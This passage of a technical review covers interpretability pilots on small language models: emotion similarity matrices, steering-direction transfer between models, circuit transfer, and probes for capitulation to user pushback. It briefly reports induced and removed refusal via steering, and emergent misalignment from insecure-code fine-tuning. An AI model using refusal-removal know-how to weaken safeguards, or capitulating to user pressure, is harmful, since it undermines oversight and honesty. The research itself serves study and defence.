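*x*′ = (*x* − *a*)/*b* and *y*′ = (*y* − *c*)/*d*, with *b* and *d* positive.

The covariance of *x*′ and *y*′ is the original covariance divided by *bd*. Their standard deviations are the original ones divided by *b* and *d* respectively. The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so *b* and *d* cancel. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the entries, which the adjustment preserves.

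Jeong notes that a nonlinear adjustment could make a difference. It could change Pearson's correlation, but Spearman's would stay the same under any increasing function, such as a logarithm or a square root.

An effective correction has to change the vectors before the researcher computes the cosines. The researcher can, for example, drop coordinates with extreme variance, scale all coordinates to the same variance, or remove the directions in which activations vary most. One step of Anthropic's method removes the directions that account for half of the variance among emotionally neutral dialogues.

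Suppose model A had a third coordinate with centred values of 20 for happy and sad and −20 for calm and angry. Happy and sad would become the closest pair, with a cosine of 0.96, and the correlation with model B would fall from 0.77 to −0.43. No rescaling of the matrix could fix this, but dropping the coordinate would restore the correlation to 0.77.

If the third coordinate were 20 for all four emotions, centring would remove it completely. Anisotropy mostly measures what all activations have in common. A high value is a warning sign, but a shared offset can't distort a matrix built from centred vectors. The distortion has to come from something that varies between texts.

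### Rounding, outliers and Gemma-3 1B

Jeong explains the Gemma-3 1B result by suggesting that the base model has hardly begun to organise emotions and that instruction training produces most of their arrangement. Jeong presents this as a hypothesis because only one model supports it, and acknowledges that the float16 number format may partly explain the result.

Ordinary rounding is probably a small part of the problem. An anisotropy of 0.997 means that about 0.3% of an activation's squared length, or 5.5% of its length, differs from one neutral sentence to another. Storing a number in float16 changes it by at most 0.05%, around a hundredth of that 5.5%. Errors build up over nine layers, and emotion averages may differ by less than unrelated sentences do, but the errors would have to grow a lot to erase the arrangement. Hollowell found that in Gemma 2, vectors extracted in bfloat16, which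 rounds more coarsely than float16, had an average cosine of at least 0.999994 with those extracted in float32.

Overflow is a bigger concern. Gemma-3's activations appear unusually long. Jeong's steering code added a vector whose length was a fixed fraction of the residual stream's. This moved Gemma-3 1B base by 7,591 units along its "happy" direction but Llama 3.2 3B base by only 16. Longer activations would explain the difference more simply than anisotropy, which is Jeong's explanation, and would also explain why values exceed float16's limit.

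The failures from about layer 12 onward come from the number format, not the model. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) ran Gemma-3 1B base in float64 and obtained usable activations after layer 13 of 26. It also reports that the installed library computed the model's normalisation layers in float32 even when everything else was in float64, which is easy to miss when checking precision. Overflow in this family was already known when *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) cited Daniel Han's post on fixing infinite activations in Gemma 3.

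Jeong read the base model at layer 9, where the values were still finite, so overflow didn't directly corrupt the base model's matrix. But overflow did limit the layer-selection rule to the first dozen layers of the base model, whereas in the chat version the rule picked layer 15. The correlation of 0.190 is therefore between the base model at 35% depth and the chat version at 58%, and some of the apparent effect of instruction training may be due to depth.

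A few outlier coordinates could explain more. Hollowell compared how strongly neutral dialogues activated each emotion vector in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. After centring, the two sets of readings correlated at −0.121. Leaving out the coordinate with the highest variance raised the correlation to 0.77, and leaving out the top two raised it to 0.92. This shows that two coordinates in a Gemma model can hide close agreement, although the measurement wasn't a dissimilarity matrix.

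Hollowell's cleaning step had a similar effect on vectors averaged from the embedding table, before any layer had run. In the 2B and 9B models, the main component of the raw vectors barely correlated with valence (0.03 to 0.07). After the step removed the three directions in which neutral dialogues varied most, the correlation was about 0.5.

Related evidence for Gemma-3 comes only from models above 1B. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that the 4B, 12B and 27B models looked anomalous on a measure of how the residual stream develops across layers. The anomaly went away when the analysis skipped the start token or removed the top one or three principal components. Jeong read activations at the last token, so the start token's own activation can't have affected the matrices, but dominant components could have.

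A float32 run of Gemma-3 1B base needs about 4 GB for the weights. If the correlations at layer 9 stayed near 0.2 in that run, rounding would not be the cause. The run would also make the later layers readable, so Jeong could compare the base and chat versions at the same depth.

The float32 run would not rule out outliers, because it would reproduce a real outlier coordinate. To test for outliers, the researcher would need to rebuild the matrix without the highest-variance coordinates, or after removing the main directions of variation in neutral text. If the correlation then jumped to 0.7 or 0.8, that would mean the emotion arrangement had been there all along. If it barely changed, Jeong's explanation would look much stronger.

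### Whether the texts produce the agreement

Every model in Jeong's twelve-model study read the same passages. If the passages for "angry" and "exasperated" both happen to describe a delayed train, any competent language model will give them similar activations, and the two emotions will look close in every matrix. The relabelling test can't detect this, because the similarity appears under the correct labels in every model.

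Hollowell's results show how much agreement between models wording alone can produce. Hollowell used four fifths of the emotions to fit a map, consisting of a rotation and one overall rescaling, from one model's emotion vectors to another's, then used the map to predict the vectors for the remaining emotions. From the 2B base model to the 27B base model, all 171 predictions were closest to the correct emotion, with a median cosine of 0.972. Across all fifteen pairs of models, only one prediction was closest to the wrong emotion.

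The test also succeeded for every emotion when the vectors came from the embedding table alone, although the median cosines were slightly lower, at 0.943 to 0.958. Hollowell then built the two models' vectors from stories on different topics, and the maps still worked. But counting the words in the stories without using a model did about as well on that task, identifying 88% of the emotions. People write about fear and joy in different words, so two models can agree on how emotions are arranged because the texts already contain that arrangement.

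A pilot could therefore reproduce a larger model's matrix without sharing any of the processing in the layers. The agreement is still meaningful, since a model has to learn its word vectors from somewhere. One control is to build a matrix from word counts, correlate it with each model's matrix, and check whether the models' matrices correlate more strongly with each other than with the word-count matrix.

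The correlation can also come mainly from a few broad groups. Jeong's list has roughly 8 pleasant and 11 unpleasant emotions, so 88 of the 210 distances are between a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion. Two models that shared only this division would still have a clearly positive correlation. Recomputing the correlation within the 28 pleasant pairs and the 55 unpleasant pairs would show whether the models agree on finer distinctions.

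Studies that fit a map between models need a similar check, especially when they use few concepts. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used six emotions, fitting each map on five and testing it on the sixth. It then shuffled the emotion labels and refitted the map to measure how well wrong pairings perform. The shuffle matters because one set of six equally spaced vectors fits onto another equally well however the labels are paired.

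### Size within a single family

In Jeong's data, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of model family, because each of the six sizes comes from a different family. The base and chat versions are also so alike that the twelve models aren't independent observations. Averaging each pair leaves six points. The rank correlation between size and anisotropy is then −0.83, with an exact *p* of 0.06 instead of the reported 0.001. For matrix spread it is −0.94, with a *p* of 0.02 instead of 0.0001.

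The only comparison across sizes within a lineage is between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it doesn't show the trend. In the chat versions, anisotropy rises from 0.627 at 3B to 0.680 at 8B, while spread stays nearly the same (0.103 and 0.106). Their matrices have a correlation of 0.919, the highest for any two of the chat models. But Meta derived the 3B model from the 8B one, so this correlation is weak evidence of what separate training at two sizes would produce.

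Hollowell's study provides better evidence on the effect of model size, though its smallest model is 2B. To measure how much disagreement sampling alone causes, Hollowell repeatedly resampled the stories for each model and compared the resulting tables of emotion similarities. Tables from the same model agreed at 0.9976 or higher in 95% of comparisons, where 1 means identical. Tables from different models agreed at 0.9917 to 0.9964. The differences between models were therefore real but very small, and changing the size altered the table about as much as instruction training did.

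These values aren't on the same scale as Jeong's rank correlations. The six models share a tokenizer and training data, but they differ in more than size, because Google distilled the 2B and 9B models from a larger model and trained the 27B model from scratch. Still, this is the closest published evidence that a small model's arrangement of emotions can persist in a model more than ten times its size.

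Work on single model families that include a model of about 1B has not measured how concepts are arranged. Hollowell, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained classifiers to recognise six emotions and a neutral class in Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B and Llama 3 models of 1B, 3B and 8B. The larger models separated the emotions better. But classifiers can tell anger from fear equally well in two models even if anger is closer to sadness in one and fear is closer in the other, so classifier accuracy can't replace a comparison of matrices.

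Qwen2.5 would be a good family for the missing experiment, because Alibaba pretrained its 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models separately. The researcher could write 100 passages for each of 21 emotions and divide them into two halves on different topics. Always comparing a matrix from one half with a matrix from the other, both within a model and between models, would prevent coincidences in particular passages from inflating the agreement.

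The comparisons within each model also show how much noise lowers the correlations. Suppose the 0.5B model's two matrices correlate at 0.80, the 7B model's at 0.90, and the matrices from different models at 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by √(0.80 × 0.90) gives an estimated noise-free correlation between the models of about 0.82. This correction is only approximate for rank correlations, but without it a researcher could mistake noise in the pilot for a real difference in how the two models arrange the concepts.

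## Single directions at one billion parameters and their transfer to larger models

Models of about 1B parameters offer better evidence on single directions than on how whole sets of concepts are arranged. Some researchers compute a direction in the small model and then repeat the procedure in a larger one, which shows whether a pilot would have predicted the larger model's result. Others fit a map between the two models and use it to transfer the small model's direction. This second method doesn't show what a pilot alone would have predicted, because fitting the map requires running the larger model.

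### What a small model's own directions can do

Armstrong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they computed the same kinds of direction in eleven chat models from 1B to 72B. Two of these directions read information from the activations without changing them:

- The sentiment direction is the difference of means between 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, with the midpoint of the class means as the threshold.
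- The correctness direction comes from 50 questions with known answers. For each question, the team subtracted the average activation on the wrong answers from the activation on the right one, and then averaged these differences. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate answer with the highest score.

The usual way to answer a multiple-choice question with a language model is to pick the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The table compares this method with the correctness direction on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

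| Model | Sentiment | TruthfulQA: usual method → direction | ARC: usual method → direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 30% → 73% | 37% → 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% → 78% | 53% → 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 41% → 81% | 58% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 29% → 66% | 45% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 40% → 71% | 52% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93% | 45% → 84% | 58% → 93% |

A pilot on Llama-3.2-1B would have predicted the larger Llama models well for sentiment and TruthfulQA, where the gain was 43 points at 1B, 44 at 8B and 40 at 70B. It would have predicted ARC poorly, because the direction scored 3 points below the usual method at 1B but 16 points above it at 8B and 24 above it at 70B. With 500 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 3-point loss doesn't show that the direction is worse at 1B, but it would have given a researcher no reason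 to expect a large gain at 8B.

Qwen2.5-1.5B would have been misleading about sentiment too, because its 67% suggests a weak representation. Sentiment directions from other models did better on its activations, so the information was present and the model's own direction or its midpoint threshold was poor. Reporting the AUROC as well would help to separate these two faults, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

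The TruthfulQA gain may come partly from how the answers are worded. Many of the dataset's right answers correct a misconception, and the direction came from other questions in the same dataset, so it could favour answers that only sound like corrections. Scoring the answers by word counts alone would show how much of the gain is possible without a language model.

### Where steering works

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction at three relative depths and counted how often the model refused harmless requests. The table gives the highest refusal rate across five steering strengths.

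| Model | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering works equally well at half and three-quarters depth. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering at half depth has no effect at any strength, so a researcher who chose that depth from the 1.5B pilot might conclude that the larger model has no such direction.

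The clearest steering result at 1B concerns a habit added by fine-tuning. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four chat models, including Llama-3.2-1B, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to ordinary questions. Syed ran 115 prompts through each model with and without this training and took the difference between the average activations. Subtracting that direction from the trained Llama model's activations cut the number of answers containing code from 83 to 32. Random vectors of the same length changed the count by at most two.

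This direction is unusual because it is the average change that the training made. Subtracting it partly undoes the training, so its success is weak evidence about concepts that a 1B model learned during pretraining.

Syed also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on secure code to test whether any training on code would give a similar direction. The activations with and without this training showed 50.0% separation and an effect size of exactly zero. Training on thousands of examples should move the activations at least slightly, so Syed appears to have compared the original model with itself. The first thing to confirm is that the run loaded the secure-code weights.

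*The Steerable Self* compares ways of steering the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, in Llama chat models that it describes only as small. Adding a difference of means shifted the traits up and down, and raised judges' scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither steering along a trained classifier's direction nor ablation worked reliably, even though both methods had the same best layer. A failed ablation in a small pilot therefore doesn't justify abandoning a direction that hasn't been tested by addition.

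Directions found without labels are less dependable. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the labelled direction with the one along which a model's activations varied most on the task's own texts. On TruthfulQA, this direction achieved 86% of the labelled direction's gain. On ARC it did worse than the usual method, and on sentiment it was 22 points less accurate than the labelled direction. These results are averages over models of all sizes, so they don't show whether unlabelled directions are harder to find at 1B.

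### Carrying a direction through a map

To carry a direction between models, a researcher needs a way to translate activations from the source model, where the direction was found, to the target model. Armstrong and colleagues did this in five steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and save the last-token activation from each, scaled to length 1.
2. Fit a map that predicts the target's activation from the source's.
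3. Send the source's activations on the direction's defining prompts through the map, and compute the difference of means again.
4. Add the resulting direction to the target at the strength chosen for the target's own direction.
5. Compare its effect with that of the target's own direction and with control directions.

The map in the second step is

*M*(*x*) = (*x* − μₓ)*W* + μᵧ,

where μₓ and μᵧ are the average activations in the two models and *W* is a table of weights. Ridge regression chooses *W* to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty matters because some source activations have more coordinates than there are prompts. Ordinary regression could then fit every prompt perfectly and still predict badly on new ones.

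For the third step, suppose the source has width two and the target has width three. If *W* turns (1, 0) into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1) into (0, 1, 1), it turns a source direction of (1, 2) into (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 3). The averages μₓ and μᵧ don't affect the result, because they cancel when one mapped class mean is subtracted from the other.

A classifier's direction must be transferred differently from a steering direction, because the classifier takes its dot product with the activations instead of adding it to them. Suppose the target's first coordinate, *y*₁, is always twice the source's, *x*₁, and the second coordinates are equal. Adding (1, 1) in the source corresponds to adding (2, 1) in the target. But a classifier that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ in the source must compute *y*₁/2 + *y*₂ in the target, so its direction changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). Sadeghi and Becker therefore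 transfer steering directions with the map from source to target, and classifier directions with the transpose of the map from target to source. Code that uses one rule for both can fail even when the models correspond perfectly.

Armstrong and colleagues measured success as recovery:

*R* = (*E*carried − *E*₀)/(*E*own − *E*₀).

*E* is the size of the effect, such as the share of harmless requests the model refuses, and *E*₀ is its value without the direction. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 72% with its own direction and 37% with a transferred one, recovery is (37 − 2)/(72 − 2) = 35/70, or 50%.

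The controls were a random direction, a random direction orthogonal to the target model's own, and a random source direction sent through a map. Random directions, with or without a map, recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so disruption alone doesn't explain the transferred direction's effect.

### Why the map's prompts matter

The first map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. It recovered an average of 54% of induced refusal across 100 pairs of models. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised the average to 102%.

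Armstrong and colleagues explain the improvement with a coverage score. A map between two models can learn how they correspond only along directions in which the source model's activations vary across the prompts.

Let corresponding activations in the two models be identical, so that the correct map changes nothing. The source direction is (3, 4), and the penalty λ is 9. After centring, the squared activations on the map's prompts add up to 81 along the first coordinate but only 1 along the second. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies each one by *s*/(*s* + λ), where *s* is that sum:

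- The first coordinate keeps 81/90, or 0.9 of its size, and becomes 2.7.
- The second keeps 1/10, or 0.1 of its size, and becomes 0.4.

The carried direction is (2.7, 0.4), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the correct direction. The coverage score is the length of the shrunken source direction divided by its original length, which is 2.73/5 = 0.55.

If extra prompts raise the second sum from 1 to 81, both coordinates keep 0.9 of their size, so the carried direction is (2.7, 3.6). It points exactly the right way, and coverage is 0.9. The remaining loss of length doesn't matter, because the researcher sets the steering strength separately.

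In general, with *X* standing for the centred source activations and δ for the source direction, the score is

*c* = |δ(*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*X*| / |δ|.

It needs no labels from the target. For refusal, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Maps fitted only on maths word problems recovered 2%.

A map may transfer a direction poorly if its training prompts cover the right subject but in a different format. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the map recovered only 16% of the gain from the ARC correctness direction. That direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, whereas the map was fitted only on questions. Adding the candidate answers to 200 questions from each dataset raised recovery to 88% on ARC, and from 77% to 98% on TruthfulQA.

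Coverage may also explain an earlier failure in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which transferred directions for steering between languages from Gemma 2 9B to the 2B model. For Bulgarian and English, the 2B model's own direction succeeded in 31% of cases and the transferred one in 1%. Directions for languages common in web text transferred better, which is consistent with the coverage explanation if the map's data contained little Bulgarian.

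High coverage doesn't guarantee success, because the two models may not correspond linearly. It also doesn't help in choosing between source models. To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations with mapped ones, using the map made from ordinary questions, and picked the source that changed the target's next-token predictions least. This raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

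### Transfer between sizes

The full study covers 110 ordered pairs of models, but only 100 for refusal, because Mistral-7B rarely refused harmful requests and so couldn't serve as a target. Once the map's data included harmful and harmless prompts, neither model family nor the difference in size had a visible effect on refusal recovery. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and a direction from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model. Results for removing refusal were broadly similar, though less consistent.

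The study compares directions at a single strength for each model, so recovery slightly above 100% doesn't mean that the carried direction is better. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%.

For the ARC correctness direction, the size of the source model did matter. Every source with at least 2.6B parameters recovered 86% or more of the target's gain, but the two smallest, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered from −25% to 89%. A negative figure means the transferred direction did worse than the usual way of choosing an answer. These two models had also gained little or nothing from their own ARC directions.

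They are missing from the ARC averages as targets for the same reason. Armstrong and colleagues excluded any target whose own direction gained less than 5 points, because calculating recovery would then mean dividing by a number near zero. This is sensible, but it means the 88% average describes only models whose own direction already works.

*VERS* (2026) also tests transfer across a large difference in size, starting from a 1.7B reasoning model. A direction that reduced paragraphs of doubt shortened that model's output by 30.2%. When mapped to models with 8B, 30B and 235B parameters, the direction shortened their output by 31.9%, 30.2% and 35.1%. Random directions mapped the same way lengthened it by 3.5% to 7.2%.

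The results depended on the choice of direction as well as the map. A difference-of-means direction transferred from the 1.7B model to the 8B model shortened the larger model's output by only 22.0%. The steering strength for the main direction also had to be tuned. The larger models answered at least 97.8% of the test questions correctly without steering, so the test can't show whether shorter reasoning would make them less accurate on harder problems.

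### The linear transferability hypothesis

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map plus a fixed offset can turn the activations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. They argue that this should work because both models learn the same underlying features, and each compresses them into a space of its own width.

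The argument is weaker for transfer from a small model to a large one. Suppose the shared features are (*a*, *b*, *c*), the small model keeps (*a*, *b*) and the large model keeps all three. A map from the small model to the large one can recover *a* and *b*, but it can only estimate *c* from any correlation with them. A concept that depends on *c* could be clear in the large model but impossible to transfer from the small one.

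One piece of evidence for the hypothesis is much weaker than it looks. Bello and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into learned features, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each with a table of 16,384 feature vectors. They fitted a linear map from the 9B table to the 2B table, found an error of about 114, and took this as a sign that the two tables are nearly linearly related.

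Unrelated tables would give almost the same error. If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the 2B table has a total length of √16,384 = 128. The 9B table has 3,584 columns, so a regression on it explains about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the variation by chance. The expected error is then 128 × √0.78, or about 113. There was little reason to expect a match, because separately trained autoencoders list their features in arbitrary order. Random matrices gave a much larger error in the paper's comparison, but that may only be because their entries were larger.

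The steering experiments test the hypothesis more directly. Bello and colleagues fitted maps on ten million tokens of general text and used them to transfer directions from the 2B model to the 9B model. They then steered the 9B model on multiple-choice tasks, using either its own direction or the transferred one. The model's preferences under the two directions were highly correlated on most tasks.

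Those correlations would be high even if the carried direction did nothing. If the unsteered preferences on three questions are −3, 0 and 4, and the model's own direction adds 1 to each, the steered preferences are −2, 1 and 5, which correlate perfectly with the unsteered ones. Subtracting the unsteered preferences before comparing the two directions would remove this problem. The paper also reports low squared errors between the two sets of preferences, but these are evidence of transfer only if they are small compared with the effect of steering.

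Their formula for carrying a direction also adds the map's fixed offset, which should cancel in a difference of means. In the earlier example, an offset of (10, 0, 0) would turn the correct direction (1, 2, 3) into (11, 2, 3), and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.55. If the code follows the formula, every carried direction contains the same extra vector.

Bello and colleagues did not test any models near 1B parameters and left open whether a very small model could steer a 70B one. Another 2025 paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used smaller models, but its maps came from each task's own data. The 2026 result from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B shows that at least one direction can transfer across a gap that large. Later work has also tried other ways to connect models. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of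 Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, place every model's activations in a shared coordinate system. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns which layers correspond instead of matching them by relative depth.

### Two less favourable results

Agarwal (2026) reports a drop in transfer for models below about 1.7B parameters. Armstrong and colleagues saw no sign of this drop in their two smallest targets, where recovery of induced refusal was 97% and 102%.

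The evidence for a threshold seems thin. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal tested the 20 ordered pairs among five models. Steering had the intended effect 71.0% of the time with carried directions, 68.0% with the targets' own directions and 65.7% with a baseline. The advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The targets' own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was little effect to transfer. Five models are also too few to locate a size threshold precisely. Still, the refusal direction is unusually easy to find, so the threshold could be real for subtler concepts.

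Syed's results are harder to reconcile with successful transfer. Directions were transferred between four models trained on insecure code, giving twelve ordered pairs. In six pairs, the transferred direction reduced the number of answers containing code, but random vectors of the same length achieved at least half of the reduction each time. None of the three directions transferred from Llama-3.2-1B reduced the number.

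| Source → target | Answers with code, before → after |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Llama-3.2-1B | 79 → 33 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Llama-3.2-1B | 79 → 56 |
| Ministral-3-3B → Llama-3.2-1B | 82 → 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 → 70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Gemma-2-2B | 49 → 49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Ministral-3-3B | 55 → 55 |

The smallest of the six reductions, from Ministral to Llama, may not be real. The trained Llama model's count without steering varied from 72 to 83 between runs, so a change of 13 is close to ordinary variation.

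Vector length could explain much of the rest. Syed found that random vectors as long as Llama's own direction barely affected the model, while random vectors as long as the direction carried from Qwen removed at least 23 of the 79 answers containing code. Both tests apparently used the same layer of Llama, so the carried direction was probably much longer than Llama's own, and long enough to disrupt the model whichever way it pointed. Directions carried from Llama to other models may have been too short to have any effect. Rescaling each carried direction to the length of the target model's own direction would test this explanation. Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem by adding every direction to a given target at the same strength.

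The maps also had little data. Syed fitted each one on the same 115 prompts that defined the direction. Activations in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 coordinates, but those from 115 prompts can vary along at most 114 independent directions. If the data included each prompt from only one version of the model, with or without the fine-tuning, it may also have contained little information about the change that fine-tuning made. These results are therefore good evidence that this set of maps failed, but weaker evidence that the models don't correspond.

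### Carrying a circuit

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tries to transfer a whole circuit instead of a direction, by predicting the larger model's circuit from the smaller one's.

They began by scoring how much each attention head and feed-forward block in the small model matters for a task. Llama-3.2-1B has 528 such components and the 3B model has 700. A table of 528 × 700 learned weights converts one set of scores into the other. Each predicted score becomes a number *m* between 0 and 1, and the target component's activation is then set to

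*m* × (activation on the original prompt) + (1 − *m*) × (activation on an altered prompt),

where the altered prompt changes the detail that determines the answer. Training adjusts the weights so that the target gives nearly its original output while keeping *m* small for most components.

Shao and colleagues judged a circuit by keeping its highest-scoring components, measuring how much of the full model's performance survived, and averaging the result over circuits of different sizes. They compared the carried circuit with one found directly in the target. The table gives their results on a multiple-choice task. The last column is the ratio of the two circuits' scores after subtracting the score of an untrained, random map (0.25, or 0.28 for the last pair) from each. Their own ratio doesn't include this subtraction.

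| Pair | Carried | Found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The transfer from Llama 1B to 3B looks complete partly because the direct method did badly on the 3B model. The carried circuit scored slightly higher at 8B (0.51) than at 3B (0.48), but the direct score at 8B was twice as high. On the two arithmetic tasks, the direct method scored 0.26 and 0.25 at 3B, about the same as a random map, so beating it there is only weak evidence of the carried circuit's quality.

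The Llama models' common origin may also have helped, since some of their components could come from the same heads and blocks. The Qwen2.5 models have no such common origin, and almost nothing transferred between them after subtracting the random score. The Qwen2.5 result is more relevant to a pilot on Qwen2.5-0.5B, although the test set had only 50 questions.

The controls don't fully show that the small model's circuit caused the gains. Shao and colleagues trained the weights normally and then shuffled the small model's scores, which lowered performance. But the weights were never trained on shuffled scores, so performance could drop even if the original scores held no useful information about the task. A better control would use the small model's real scores for a different task. If performance were just as good, the weights would be producing a general-purpose circuit for the larger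 model.

### What transfer means for a pilot

A successful map shows that two models correspond along some direction, but not that a pilot would have predicted the larger model's behaviour, because the researcher must first run the larger model on hundreds or thousands of prompts to transfer a direction. Armstrong and colleagues also used each target model's own direction to set the steering strength, and calculated recovery only where that direction worked. A recovery of 101% therefore means that the small model's direction matches an effect already known to exist in the larger model.

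For refusal, the correspondence might be fairly shallow. The 32 added prompts were unlabeled, but half were harmful and half harmless. The map could learn only to match the main difference between these groups in one model to the main difference in the other. Any two models that separate the groups would then show high recovery, even if they represented individual prompts quite differently.

Shuffling the pairs within each group would control for this, by matching the source's activation on one harmful prompt with the target's activation on another. If recovery stays near 100%, the map needs only the difference between the groups. The study's random source directions don't test this, because they went through the map made from ordinary questions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that transfer saves no labelling here. A refusal direction computed directly in the target from the same 32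 prompts worked about as well, with 97% recovery.

Transferring a direction between models is more useful when labels are scarce. A correctness direction transferred to a new model was about as useful as 25 labelled ARC questions for that model. With only ten labelled reviews, a transferred sentiment direction was 9 points more accurate than one built from labels in the target model. A researcher who already has labels for a small model can reuse them this way, but needs access to the larger model's activations.

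On ARC, a direction's effect in a small model did not always predict its effect in a larger one. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained almost nothing from their own ARC directions, so a pilot on either would have been grounds for giving up. Yet in the best case, a direction transferred from one of them recovered 89% of a larger model's gain. One possible reason is that the map discards parts of the small model's activations that have no counterpart in the larger model, along with some noise.

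To test prediction properly, a researcher would compute many directions separately in each model, without using the map. They would record the pilot's results before running the larger model, then check whether the concepts that worked best in the pilot also worked best in the larger model.

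## Results that change with model size

The only way to check whether a pilot's results hold in larger models is to run the same procedure separately at several sizes. Aamir and Bin Adil did this for capitulation in eight chat models from 0.5B to 14B parameters.

### Capitulation from 0.5B to 14B

The researchers fixed their hypotheses, thresholds and order of work before collecting any data. From a pool of 568 trivia questions, they tested each model only on those it first answered correctly. A scripted user then raised four types of objection, such as plain doubt or an emotional appeal. These were the same types as in their earlier study of two small models, but each now had five wordings. Every model saw the same wording for the same question.

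As in that study, a usable direction needed a held-out AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score above the shuffled-label threshold. Neither model in that study met both criteria. Matched questions are those that produced at least one flip to a wrong answer and one hold.

| Model | Matched questions | Best layer (relative depth) | Held-out AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
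| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 3 (13%) | 0.678 | 0.686 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 23 (82%) | 0.632 | 0.580 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 33 (92%) | 0.617 | 0.572 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 19 (68%) | 0.778 | 0.574 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 31 (65%) | 0.720 | 0.618 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 13 (81%) | 0.569 | 0.559 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 15 (54%) | 0.655 | 0.603 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 24 (75%) | 0.710 | 0.602 | yes |

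The positive control scored 1.000 in all eight models, but only the three larger than 3B passed. The original plan included only Qwen 1.5B and 7B and Llama 1B and 8B, and those four show the same split by size.

### Other explanations for the jump

Qwen 3B and 7B had similar numbers of matched questions (66 and 75), so the amount of data doesn't explain the jump from 0.617 to 0.778 between them. Llama had 84 matched questions at every size.

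Qwen2.5-0.5B has only 17 matched questions. If it had a direction as good as the 7B model's, and each matched question gave two flips and two holds, the earlier formula would predict a held-out AUROC of about 0.73 if the activations have 17 effective dimensions, or 0.69 if they have 100. With so few episodes, the standard error is about 0.06, so the observed 0.678 is within about one standard error of both predictions. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the only Qwen model in the usual pilot range about whether the direction is present at that size.

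Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the 14B model may have scored lower than the 7B model because it flipped less often, which left less data. By the same formula, going from 75 to 61 matched questions should lower the AUROC by only about 0.01, but it was 0.058 lower. Ordinary sampling variation is a better explanation. Each AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.03, so a gap of 0.058 is unremarkable.

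Llama's rise in AUROC from 0.655 at 3B to 0.710 at 8B is no more certain. Llama-8B also passed the threshold by only 0.010. With a threshold of 0.65, Llama-3B would have passed too, and with a threshold of 0.75, only Qwen-7B would have passed. AUROC is continuous, so the size at which a usable direction "emerges" depends partly on the researchers' choice of threshold.

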